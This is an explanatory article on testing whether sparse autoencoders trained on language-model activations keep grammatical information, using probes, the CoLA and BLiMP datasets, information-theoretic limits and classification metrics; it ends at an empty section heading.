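# Whether sparse autoencoders preserve syntactic information in language models, and how to measure it

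## What does a sparse autoencoder do to a model's activations, and how is grammatical knowledge tested?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. It takes the long list of numbers that the language model computes at one point in a text, converts it to a short list of active features, and uses those features to approximately rebuild the original numbers. Many claims about how language models work now rely on such features, so it matters what information is lost in the conversion. Grammar is a good thing to check because fluent text depends on it and linguists have spent decades collecting sentences that test it.

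### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole sentence:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · … · P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector (its embedding) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the present one, and a feedforward block then processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector and leave the old contents in place. In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use in *A Primer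 on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the vector for token i after layer l is

xᵢˡ = xᵢˡ⁻¹ + Attnˡ + FFNˡ

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It consists of the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added, and the layers communicate only through it. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use for experiments, and can have tens of thousands in large models. An activation, written x, is this vector for one token at one layer. (Some SAEs work on the output of a single attention or feedforward block instead.)

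Suppose a model is given "The keys to the cabinet" and must predict whether "is" or "are" comes next. The word "keys" gives the subject's number, but the model makes its prediction at "cabinet", three words later, so an attention head has to carry the number from one position to the other. At any layer in the middle of the network, the activation of at least one of those five words must encode the number, because later layers have no other source for it. If a researcher replaces all the activations at that layer with approximations, the later layers can get the number only from the approximations.

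### From activation to latents and back

Activations are hard to interpret by looking at their entries, or at individual neurons, one by one. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap causes little interference as long as few features are active at once. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) therefore treat each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large unknown set, and train an SAE to find that set.

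Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as an encoder, a decoder and a training loss:

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix and sets every negative result to zero (ReLU). The entries of the resulting code z are called latents, and z has far more entries than x. The GPT-2 SAEs in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), for example, have about 32,000 latents for activations with 768 entries. Each latent's direction is one column of the decoder matrix W_dec, and the reconstruction x̂ adds up these directions, each multiplied by its latent's value in z. The SAE learns the constant vectors b_pre and b_enc along with the matrices. The reconstruction error is x − x̂.

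The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents times a constant λ. It pushes most latents to zero, but it also shrinks the ones that stay active because it penalizes their size. The top-k SAE avoids this shrinkage by keeping the k largest latents, zeroing the rest and training on reconstruction alone. This also lets the experimenter set the number of active latents directly. Gao and colleagues found that the top-k SAE reconstructs better than the L1 version at equal sparsity. JumpReLU, another common design, zeroes each latent that falls below a learned threshold.

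In a small example, activations have two entries and the SAE has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, and b_pre is zero. Multiplying x = (3, 1) by each direction gives 3, 1 and −1. ReLU turns these into the code (3, 1, 0), which rebuilds x exactly with two active latents. A top-k SAE with k = 1 keeps only the largest value, so z = (3, 0, 0), x̂ = (3, 0) and the error is (0, 1). An L1 SAE with λ = 2 scores the possible codes as follows.

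| Code z | Reconstruction x̂ | Error x − x̂ | Squared error | L1 penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 6 |

No code does better than (2, 0, 0) with these directions, and an encoder bias b_enc of −1 on every latent produces that code. The penalty removes the small latent and shrinks the large one from 3 to 2.

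Suppose the second entry of x encodes whether the subject is plural (+1) or singular (−1). The top-k SAE reconstructs both (3, 1) and (3, −1) as (3, 0). This keeps 90% of each vector's squared length, which is good by the usual measure, but erases the difference between singular and plural.

### Why a loss of grammar would matter

Researchers use SAEs to list the latents active when a model produces some output, to find the ones that cause it, and to change the model's behaviour by editing them. To find out why a model wrote "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher would look through the active latents. If the information that the subject is plural were only in the reconstruction error, none of those latents would contain it, and the researcher would attribute the verb to something else.

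SAEs of realistic size leave a good deal out. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, its predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. OpenAI acknowledges in its public summary of the work, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), that the SAE does not capture all of the model's behaviour.

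The error is partly systematic. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, could predict about half of the error vector from the original activation with a linear map, which suggested to them that SAEs mostly fail to learn certain whole subspaces. Larger and smaller SAEs also had high error on mostly the same contexts. This makes the toy example more plausible, because an error concentrated in particular subspaces could erase one property and leave the rest intact, whereas noise would blur every property a little. These measurements do not show whether grammatical information is lost. They also exclude the first 200 tokens of each text, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. Sentences in grammar tests are usually about a dozen words long, so the error on them may well be smaller.

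*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, a recent paper, describes experiments that subtract chosen features from the original activation, so whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in the model. This prevents reconstruction error from changing the model's behaviour during the experiment, but the explanation is still based only on the latents.

SAEs also find features that look grammatical. *LangFIR* (2026), a paper on steering a model's output language, lists syntactic patterns among the things that SAE features capture, citing Cunningham and colleagues. Their case studies include latents for apostrophes, full stops and the word "the", and one that is active inside parentheses and predicts the closing parenthesis. These features show that some grammatical information is preserved, but they don't measure how much is lost.

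### What syntactic information is

Syntax is the system by which words combine into phrases and sentences. Linguists distinguish it from morphology, which concerns the forms of single words, and from semantics, which concerns meaning. The syntactic information at issue here is mainly of these kinds:

- Agreement: "The keys to the cabinet are on the table." The verb is plural because of "keys", although "cabinet" stands closer to it.
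- Word category: "The clerks record every record twice." The first "record" is a verb and the second a noun.
- Constituent structure, the grouping of words into phrases: "The brother of my neighbour sings." The first five words form a unit that "he" could replace. "My neighbour sings" does not form one here, though the words are adjacent and would make a fine sentence alone.
- Long-distance dependencies: "What did Betsy paint a picture of?" The word "what" belongs with "of", six words later.

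Researchers can test for syntactic information directly, for instance by checking whether they can identify a word's category from an activation. More often, they test for it indirectly through acceptability, which is native speakers' judgment of whether a sentence is well formed. Anyone who reliably rejects "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" must have kept track of the subject, "keys".

### CoLA and BLiMP

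*Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) introduced the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), a set of 10,657 English sentences from 23 linguistics publications, including syntax textbooks, a reference work on verbs and a dissertation on questions. Linguists invent such sentences to illustrate specific points, so an unacceptable one usually has a single identifiable fault and otherwise resembles an acceptable one. The task is to judge whether a sentence is acceptable without seeing another to compare it to.

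The labels are the original authors' judgments wherever possible. Warstadt and colleagues dropped sentences that the source had marked as questionable and counted the more doubtful ones as unacceptable. They replaced rare words and completed fragments, so that "The Bill's book" became "The Bill's book has a red cover". They also left out some kinds of unacceptable sentences, including those that break rules taught in school (such as by ending with a preposition) and those that are odd only because of facts about the world. The resulting dataset has more acceptable sentences than unacceptable ones, which complicates the scoring.

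Five doctoral students in linguistics judged 200 of CoLA's sentences, and their majority verdict contradicted the label on 13% of them. Warstadt and colleagues attribute one or two percentage points of that to scanning errors and the rest to missing context or dialect differences. A classifier that matched every label would therefore reproduce some judgments that most trained speakers reject, and a small difference between two CoLA scores deserves little weight.

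*BLiMP* (2019), the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, tests grammatical knowledge with pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect, where one is grammatical and the other is not. An example is "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, which cover 12 grammatical phenomena. A program generated the pairs from expert-written grammars, and human judges agreed with the labels 96.4% of the time. Because the pairs were generated automatically, many of the sentences are ones nobody would write.

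For each minimal pair, the test checks whether the language model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Guessing scores 50%, and the test doesn't require training a classifier. Warstadt and colleagues point out that the probability of a single sentence cannot measure acceptability without some correction, because it also depends on the sentence's length and on how rare its words are. These influences largely cancel within a minimal pair, so the two probabilities can be compared directly.

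Neither dataset measures syntax alone. CoLA's unacceptable sentences include "Maryann should leaving", which has a morphological fault, and "Kim persuaded it to rain", which has a semantic one. BLiMP also tests irregular verb forms and the meaning of quantifiers such as "at most". An SAE that preserved sentence structure but garbled irregular verb forms would lose points on both datasets. BLiMP labels each set of examples by field of linguistics, so its syntax results are fairly easy to separate from the rest. For CoLA, Warstadt and colleagues annotated only the development set, about a thousand sentences, by type of construction.

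### Probes

CoLA asks for a verdict on one sentence, and a language model gives only probabilities. Researchers bridge the gap with a probe, a simple classifier that they train to read a property from a model's internal vectors while the model itself stays fixed. The usual choice is logistic regression. It multiplies each entry of a vector v by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

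P(acceptable) = σ(w · v + b)

Here v may be an activation, a set of latents or a reconstruction. A sentence has one activation per token, so the experimenter must either pick one, often the last, or average them. The experimenter then fits w and b on labelled sentences and tests the probe on new ones. In the toy example, a probe with weights (0, 1) recovers the subject's number perfectly from x, but no probe of any kind could do so from x̂.

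A probe's score means little by itself. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a probe that scores 87.8. Whether that is high depends on the score from always guessing the most common label, and on the same probe's score on vectors from a model with random weights, which contain a surprising amount of readable information. A powerful probe may also memorise its training examples. One check is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. If it still scores well, a high score can come from memorisation rather than from information in the vectors. This check suits properties of single words, but Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply it to properties of whole sentences, such as acceptability.

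Even a sound probe shows only that information can be read from an activation. The probe is trained separately from the language model, so it may detect a property that plays no part in the model's predictions.

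## What would count as preserving syntactic information?

The gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses matters for SAEs too. Someone who reports that an SAE "preserves syntax" could mean any of four things:

- A probe can still read grammatical properties from the reconstruction x̂.
- A probe can read them from the latents z.
- The model still behaves grammatically after splicing, when its later layers run on reconstructions in place of the original activations.
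- Particular latents stand for grammatical properties, and the model uses them.

A researcher who worries that the SAE damages the model mainly needs the claim about behaviour. One who wants to explain why the model wrote "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" needs the claim about particular latents, which is much harder to establish. Because probing is the easiest test to run, researchers may run only a probe and infer the other claims without testing them.

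### How the four claims come apart

Suppose again that an activation's second entry is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and that an SAE shrinks this entry to ±0.1 but reconstructs everything else exactly. A probe trained on the reconstructions loses almost no accuracy, because it can learn a weight ten times as large. The model's later layers have fixed weights, so they receive a tenth of the usual signal and may well produce "is" after "cabinet". The subject's number can then still be recovered from x̂, even though the model's behaviour has changed.

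The model's behaviour can also stay the same when the probe fails. Acceptability probes often read the activation at a sentence's last token, usually a full stop. In a model that predicts text from left to right, this activation affects only the predictions for whatever follows the sentence. If an SAE removed all grammatical information from that activation but reconstructed the activations at earlier tokens well, the probe would perform at chance, while the sentence's probability and the model's score on BLiMP's minimal pairs would stay the same.

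The latents can encode a distinction that the reconstruction lacks. If one latent is active for plural subjects and another for singular ones, but both have the same decoder direction, the codes (3, 0) and (0, 3) decode to the same vector. An SAE is unlikely to learn two identical decoder directions, but similar ones would still make the distinction smaller in the reconstruction.

A probe on the latents can also succeed when no latent stands for a grammatical property. For example, an SAE might have separate latents for "keys", "dogs" and other plural nouns, and the probe can detect plurals by giving each of these a positive weight. In a related case, called absorption, the SAE has a general latent for plurals, but the latent for "keys" includes plurality in its own direction and the general one stays off for that word. For this reason, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse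 Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, warn against treating an inactive latent as evidence that the information is absent.

Showing that the model uses a latent is harder still. The obvious test is to change the latent and see whether the output changes, but this can mislead, as Lamsiyah and colleagues show with a small example based on an argument by Makelov, Lange and Nanda. A model's activation is (2, 0, 1) for input A and (0, 0, 0) for input B, and its output is the sum of the second and third entries, so 1 for A and 0 for B. The first entry differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is zero for both inputs, so normally only the third makes the outputs differ.

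Now a researcher copies A's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) into B. B's activation becomes (1, 1, 0), and its output rises to 1, the same as A's. A latent with that direction would track the input, and editing it would change the output as predicted. But the model's own computation runs entirely through the third entry, which the edit did not change.

Conversely, a model may really use a latent even though splicing ruins its grammar. As in the experiments on narrative mechanisms, researchers can leave the reconstruction error in place and add only the change to the original activation:

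x′ = x + W_dec(z′ − z)

Here z′ is the edited code. If z′ equals z, the activation does not change. With this kind of edit, a latent for grammatical number might control the verb's form even in an SAE whose full reconstructions are poor.

Lamsiyah and colleagues, who surveyed 138 studies of SAEs, conclude that each kind of claim needs its own kind of evidence. They separate four outcomes:

- recoverability: whether the SAE finds the structure it is supposed to find;
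- semantic interpretability: whether the description of a latent predicts when it is active or what it does;
- mechanistic faithfulness: whether an explanation identifies computations that the original model performs;
- behavioural utility: whether the SAE helps with some task.

Although these do not match the four senses of preservation one for one, the survey's standards of evidence still apply. Under those standards, a claim about prediction, including any claim that a probe can read grammar, needs held-out data, a relevant baseline and checks for confounding. For a claim about mechanism, a targeted intervention with the predicted effect counts as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence would also control for reconstruction error and test other routes through the model. A better probe score is therefore better evidence that grammar can be read, but no probe score is evidence that the model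 uses it.

Negative results need similar care. The survey notes that a failed search for a grammatical latent could be due to the choice of activation, the SAE's constraints, its training data or its encoder. The survey argues from published work and includes no new experiments on models. It doesn't need them to show that some of the four claims can hold while others fail, since one counterexample is enough. How often this happens in real SAEs is an empirical question.

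### The information limit, and why probe scores can break it

Information theory does put one firm limit on what an SAE can preserve. Let Y be a grammatical property, such as the number of the subject. The mutual information between Y and an activation is

I(Y; x) = H(Y) − H(Y | x)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits and H(Y | x) is what remains of it for someone who knows x. If half of all subjects are plural, H(Y) is one bit, and an activation that settles the question carries that whole bit. The SAE computes z from x alone and x̂ from z alone, and no computation can add information about Y that its input lacked. For a single token, then,

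I(Y; x̂) ≤ I(Y; z) ≤ I(Y; x)

This is the data processing inequality. In the earlier example, x carries one bit about number, but x̂ carries none because the top-k SAE reconstructs both (3, 1) and (3, −1) as (3, 0).

The limit is less useful in practice than it looks, because mutual information counts every difference, however small. An entry shrunk from ±1 to ±0.001 still carries its full bit. A linear probe's score depends on how well a weighted sum, fitted to a limited number of examples, predicts Y, so it doesn't measure mutual information.

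Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a kind of information that is closer to this. They fix a family V of allowed predictors, and ask how much those predictors can learn about Y. In the notation of *Conditional probing* (2021), a paper that applies the idea to probes, the usable information in a representation R is

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

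where H_V is the lowest uncertainty that any predictor in V can reach. V can be the set of linear probes. Unlike mutual information, this quantity can increase through computation. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the measure to test datasets, explains that processing the input creates no new information but can make existing information easier to use.

An SAE can do exactly this. Suppose an activation is a single number, −1, 0 or 1, each equally common, and a property is present whenever the number is not zero. No linear probe on x gets more than two of the three cases right, because one cutoff cannot separate the middle value from both ends. An encoder with the directions 1 and −1, followed by ReLU, produces these codes:

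| Activation x | Latents z | Reconstruction x̂ | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0, 1) | −1 | present |
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | absent |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | present |

A probe that adds the two latents is right every time. The decoder subtracts the second latent from the first and recovers x exactly, and a linear probe on that reconstruction again gets only two out of three right. So if a probe scores higher on z than on x, the SAE may have made the property easier for a linear rule to find, but it has not added any grammatical information.

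The relation between z and x̂ is tighter because the decoder contains no ReLU. The reconstruction is an affine function of the latents, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant: x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre. Substituting this into a linear probe on x̂ gives

w · x̂ + b = (W_decᵀ w) · z + (w · b_pre + b)

The right-hand side is a linear probe on z that gives the same answer as the probe on x̂ for every token. The best linear probe on z is therefore at least as good as the best one on x̂.

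With limited data, a probe on z can still score lower than a probe on x̂. For a GPT-2 SAE with 32,000 latents, a probe on z has 32,000 weights, about three for every sentence in CoLA, while a probe on x̂ has 768. With so many weights, the probe can fit its training labels in many different ways, most of which will do badly on new sentences. A lower score on z than on x̂ is therefore a reason to suspect the probe's training, since the decoder cannot add information that is missing from z.

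The information limit no longer holds after averaging over tokens. With the same encoder, suppose one sentence has two tokens with activations 1 and −1, and another has two tokens with activation 0. The average activation is 0 for both sentences, but their average latents are (½, ½) and (0, 0), so the averaged latents carry information that the averaged activations have lost. The limit still holds for full token sequences, and the averaged x̂ is still an affine function of the averaged z.

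Because of these complications, comparing two probe scores is a rough guide to what the SAE removed. A more direct comparison could use the method from *Conditional probing*, which trains one probe on a baseline representation and another on the baseline together with a second representation, then takes the difference in performance. With the reconstruction x̂ as the baseline and the original activation x as the addition, the difference would estimate how much adding x improves on a probe given only x̂. This could expose a loss that equal scores hide, for instance if the probes on x and x̂ make mistakes on different sentences.

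A property can also be easy to read from an activation while making up very little of it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports an example from the top layers of a speech model tuned to identify speakers. A probe could read phonetic information there with fair accuracy, but phonetic features contributed almost nothing when the experimenters tried to rebuild the activations from them. Dropping such a property would barely increase the loss of an SAE trained to minimize squared error. The result concerns speech, so it shows only that this combination is possible.

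### Do good probe scores predict grammatical behaviour?

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do better on grammar tests when probes can read syntax more accurately from their activations. It compared probe performance with accuracy on BLiMP across 32 openly available models of up to 8 billion parameters. The experiment did not include SAEs.

Agarwal and colleagues trained three probes to recover dependency parses, which are trees that link each word to the word it depends on, such as a subject to its verb. The first, the structural probe, learns a linear map under which the squared distance between two words' vectors matches the number of links between them in the tree. The second is a variant with a more constrained map, and the third predicts which word each word depends on. They trained all three on parsed sentences from the Penn Treebank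 and scored them by the share of correct links recovered. They picked a layer for each model by its score on held-out Treebank sentences, then ran the probes on BLiMP's grammatical sentences.

They also trained a control probe to estimate how far apart two words are in GloVe, an older system that gives each word the same vector in every context. This task should not involve syntax. If a model's activations are good in general, all four probes may do well, and the model may do well on BLiMP, for reasons other than syntax.

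The relation between probe scores and BLiMP accuracy was weak, and for none of the syntax probes did it reach statistical significance:

| Syntax probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal variant | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

An adjusted R² of 0.049 means the structural probe's score accounts for about 5% of the differences in accuracy between models. For subject-verb agreement, where parse structure would be most expected to matter, the slopes were slightly negative and far from significant. Among 13 grammatical phenomena, only agreement between pronouns like "herself" and their antecedents showed a significant relation, and only for the first two probes. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even that relation, because the control probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms.

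They then looked at individual sentences. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the critical link is between "prints" and "aggravate". For most models, on three of four difficult sets of pairs, the probe's success at finding the critical link matched the model's success on the pair in only 40–60% of cases. Two unrelated outcomes would match half the time if at least one of them occurred half the time.

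If probe scores on original activations predict so poorly which models handle grammar well, a probe score on x̂ is poor evidence of how the model will behave after splicing. But the study compares different models, whereas an SAE experiment compares one model before and after splicing. A closer test would check whether, across many SAEs for the same model, those with better probe scores on x̂ also leave the model with better BLiMP scores.

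Defenders of probing can also object that the statistics are too weak to show that probing "does not at all" predict performance. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, but with 32 models a correlation must reach about 0.35 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a modest real relation could easily have gone undetected.

Another objection is that these probes test for whole parse trees, while BLiMP tests specific contrasts. Probes that target grammaticality directly do better. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained one to distinguish ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. In six models, it separated acceptable from unacceptable sentences in both BLiMP and CoLA better than the models' own probabilities did. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations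 of grammaticality in neural language models*, used a simpler probe, the direction from the average ungrammatical sentence to the average grammatical one. It succeeded on between 13% and 94% of BLiMP's 67 sets, depending on the model. Training it on unlikely grammatical sentences and likely ungrammatical ones lowered its accuracy by at most about three percentage points, so it was not merely detecting probable text.

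These results support using probes to measure what is in the activations, but probe scores can still disagree with the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues found rank correlations of only 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP between their probe's scores and the models' log-probabilities. Part of this disagreement is expected, because a sentence's probability depends on more than its grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, confirmed on 280,000 sentence pairs that probability is poor at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when the sentences are unrelated. Yet even on minimal pairs, Li and Kim found some BLiMP sets where the probe beat probability in nearly all models and others where probability beat the probe. An SAE could therefore appear harmless by one measure but not the other, depending on the construction.

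### Preservation as a matter of degree

For a single sentence, preservation can be all or nothing, depending on whether the model still gives "are" the higher probability after splicing. Over a whole dataset it is a matter of degree, and an average can hide a complete loss on one kind of grammar. If an SAE reduced the model's accuracy from 90% to chance (50%) on one of BLiMP's 67 sets and left the others intact, the overall score would fall by only 0.6 percentage points. It makes more sense to ask how much of each kind of grammar survives, and in which of the four senses, than to ask whether "syntax" survives.

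A pass mark doesn't show how much accuracy a probe loses. Li and Kim count a probe as successful if it scores significantly above a probe trained on shuffled labels, by at least five percentage points. That is reasonable for their question, which is whether models represent grammaticality at all. It would be far too lenient as a test of preservation, because a probe that fell from 95% on x to 60% on x̂ would still pass.

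A drop from x to x̂ that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the SAE preserved the information, though researchers commonly report it that way. Suppose a probe scores 80% on the original activations and 78% on the reconstructions, each on 1,000 sentences. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about −1.6 to 5.6 points, so the drop is not significant but the loss could still be substantial. If 70% of the sentences are acceptable, a classifier that accepts everything scores 70%, and the original probe's advantage over it is 10 points. A loss of 5.6 points would be more than half of that advantage. The retained share, which is the fraction of the advantage that survives, is therefore more informative than the raw drop.

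Testing both versions on the same sentences and comparing the results sentence by sentence usually narrows the interval, but a small or noisy experiment will still tend to find "no significant loss" even if the SAE lost syntactic information. To support a claim of preservation, the researcher has to choose the largest acceptable loss in advance, known as an equivalence margin, and show that the data rule out anything larger.

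## What do accuracy and F1 show when most sentences are acceptable?

The retained share depends on the score used to calculate it, usually accuracy or F1 for a binary classifier. Both can stay high after an SAE has removed most of the information a probe relied on. CoLA contains more than twice as many acceptable sentences as unacceptable ones, so a probe that accepts nearly everything is right most of the time.

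### The scores, worked out on one example

Suppose that a test set contains 700 acceptable and 300 unacceptable sentences. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A researcher trains one probe on the original activations x and another on the reconstructions x̂, and counts their answers:

| Sentence and answer | Name | Probe on x | Probe on x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, accepted | True positive (TP) | 630 | 665 |
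| Acceptable, rejected | False negative (FN) | 70 | 35 |
| Unacceptable, rejected | True negative (TN) | 180 | 75 |
| Unacceptable, accepted | False positive (FP) | 120 | 225 |

The four counts for a probe make up its confusion matrix. Here "acceptable" is the positive class, but the researcher could equally choose "unacceptable". Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

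Precision is the share of accepted sentences that really are acceptable, and recall is the share of acceptable sentences that the probe accepts. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

With "unacceptable" as the positive class, TP and TN trade places in these formulas, and so do FP and FN. That gives each class its own precision, recall and F1. Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, and balanced accuracy is the average of the two recalls:

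balanced accuracy = ½ · [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between true and predicted labels, with each label coded as 0 or 1. It runs from −1 to 1:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The last column of the next table gives the scores of a classifier that ignores its input and always answers "acceptable".

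| Score | Probe on x | Probe on x̂ | Always "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| F1, acceptable class | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| F1, unacceptable class | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Macro F1 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| MCC | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0 |

The probe on x rejects 180 of the 300 unacceptable sentences, while the probe on x̂ rejects 75. F1 for the acceptable class falls by only three points, partly because the second probe accepts 35 more of the acceptable sentences and partly because F1 does not count true negatives.

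Computing the area under the ROC curve (AUC) requires more than a confusion matrix. A probe gives each sentence a probability of being acceptable, and the researcher converts it to a yes or no with a cutoff, normally 0.5. The ROC curve plots the share of acceptable sentences accepted against the share of unacceptable sentences accepted as the cutoff moves from 1 to 0. The area under it equals the chance that a random acceptable sentence gets a higher probability than a random unacceptable one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A confusion matrix gives only one point on this curve. Joining that point to the curve's two ends with straight lines gives an area equal to the balanced accuracy.

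Opitz (2024) notes in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that some papers use the name "macro F1" for a different score, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, and that the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5. In the example, both versions give 0.76 for the probe on x, but for the probe on x̂ the second gives 0.65 and the first gives 0.60. Opitz also found that only 23.8% of 42 papers describing shared tasks (competitions in which teams classify the same data) gave a formula for their score. In one such task, a team developed its system using one version of macro F1 and later learned that the organisers had scored it with the other.

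### CoLA's imbalance and the classifier that accepts everything

In CoLA, 70.5% of the sentences are acceptable. Warstadt and colleagues divide the corpus into 17 "in-domain" publications, which supply the training set and half of the development set, and six "out-of-domain" ones, which are used only for development and testing. They report that 71.3% of in-domain sentences and 69.2% of out-of-domain sentences are acceptable. The in-domain figure seems to be a small error, because its total leaves out 93 sentences from one source, and adding up the sources gives 70.6%. The share varies between publications, from 57.1% in a paper on relative clauses to 84.5% in one of the textbooks, so a researcher who tests on part of CoLA should count the labels in that part.

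The score of the always-"acceptable" classifier follows directly from this share. Let p be the fraction of acceptable sentences among N. The classifier has TP = pN, FP = (1 − p)N and no negatives of either kind, so its accuracy is p, its precision is p and its recall is 1. Therefore

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

At p = 0.7, a classifier that labels every sentence acceptable has an F1 of 1.4/1.7, or 0.82. Its F1 is 0.67 when the classes are equal and 0.95 when 90% of sentences are acceptable. An F1 of 0.82 on CoLA may therefore look like a good result even when the classifier ignores the content of the sentences.

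Warstadt and colleagues chose MCC because accuracy and F1 favour classifiers biased towards the majority class, while two unrelated sets of labels have an MCC of 0 on average, whatever the class shares. Warstadt and Bowman (2019), in *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments*, gave the same reason when they used CoLA as a probing task. For a classifier that labels every sentence acceptable, the MCC formula gives 0/0. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, replace the empty cells of the confusion matrix with a small number and take the limit as it approaches 0, which gives an MCC of 0.

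Accuracy and MCC gave different rankings of models in the original CoLA experiments. On the in-domain test set, one model had an accuracy of 72.8% and an MCC of 0.196. Another had a higher MCC of 0.253, but its accuracy was 65.2%, well below what a model would get by accepting every sentence. The second model had learned more about acceptability but rejected more of the acceptable sentences.

Accuracy and F1 can also be high on an imbalanced test set when a classifier fails completely on the rarer class. In an example from Chicco and Jurman, a classifier gets 90 of 91 positive cases right and all nine negative cases wrong. Its accuracy is 0.90, slightly below the 0.91 it would get by labeling every case positive. Its F1 is 0.95, but its MCC is −0.03.

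### Which class counts as positive

F1 depends on which class the researcher treats as positive, while accuracy, balanced accuracy, macro F1 and MCC do not. In the example, F1 falls from 0.87 to 0.84 if "acceptable" is positive and from 0.65 to 0.37 if "unacceptable" is positive, even though this choice doesn't change the predictions.

Which class F1 describes often depends on a software default. Many researchers compute the score with *f1_score* from scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, and by default this function reports F1 only for the class labelled 1. In CoLA, 1 means acceptable, which is the majority class, so a paper that says only "F1" has most likely reported F1 for acceptable sentences. The function can also average F1 over the classes. The "macro" setting counts the classes equally, while the "weighted" setting counts each class by its number of sentences, so the majority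 class again dominates the score.

This default clashes with the usual advice to use F1 for imbalanced data. The guide *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) still calls F1 especially useful in imbalanced settings. The advice makes sense when the positive class is rare, as in information retrieval, where F1 originated and only a few documents are relevant. A search engine that returns everything has very low precision, so its F1 is close to zero. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that the gap between perfect predictions and the best random guessing depends strongly on how common the positive class is. F1 can fall anywhere between nearly 0 and 1 for a rare class, but for a common class, such as CoLA's acceptable sentences, it is always high if the researcher sets the cutoff to maximize it.

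F1 also depends on the class shares in the test set, even when the probe's recall on each class stays the same. If the probe on x̂ kept its recalls of 95% on acceptable sentences and 25% on unacceptable ones in a test set with equal classes, its F1 for acceptable sentences would be 0.70 instead of 0.84. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) proves that, with both recalls fixed, F1 falls as the positive class becomes rarer. F1 scores from datasets with different class shares are therefore not comparable.

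### Computing the retained share

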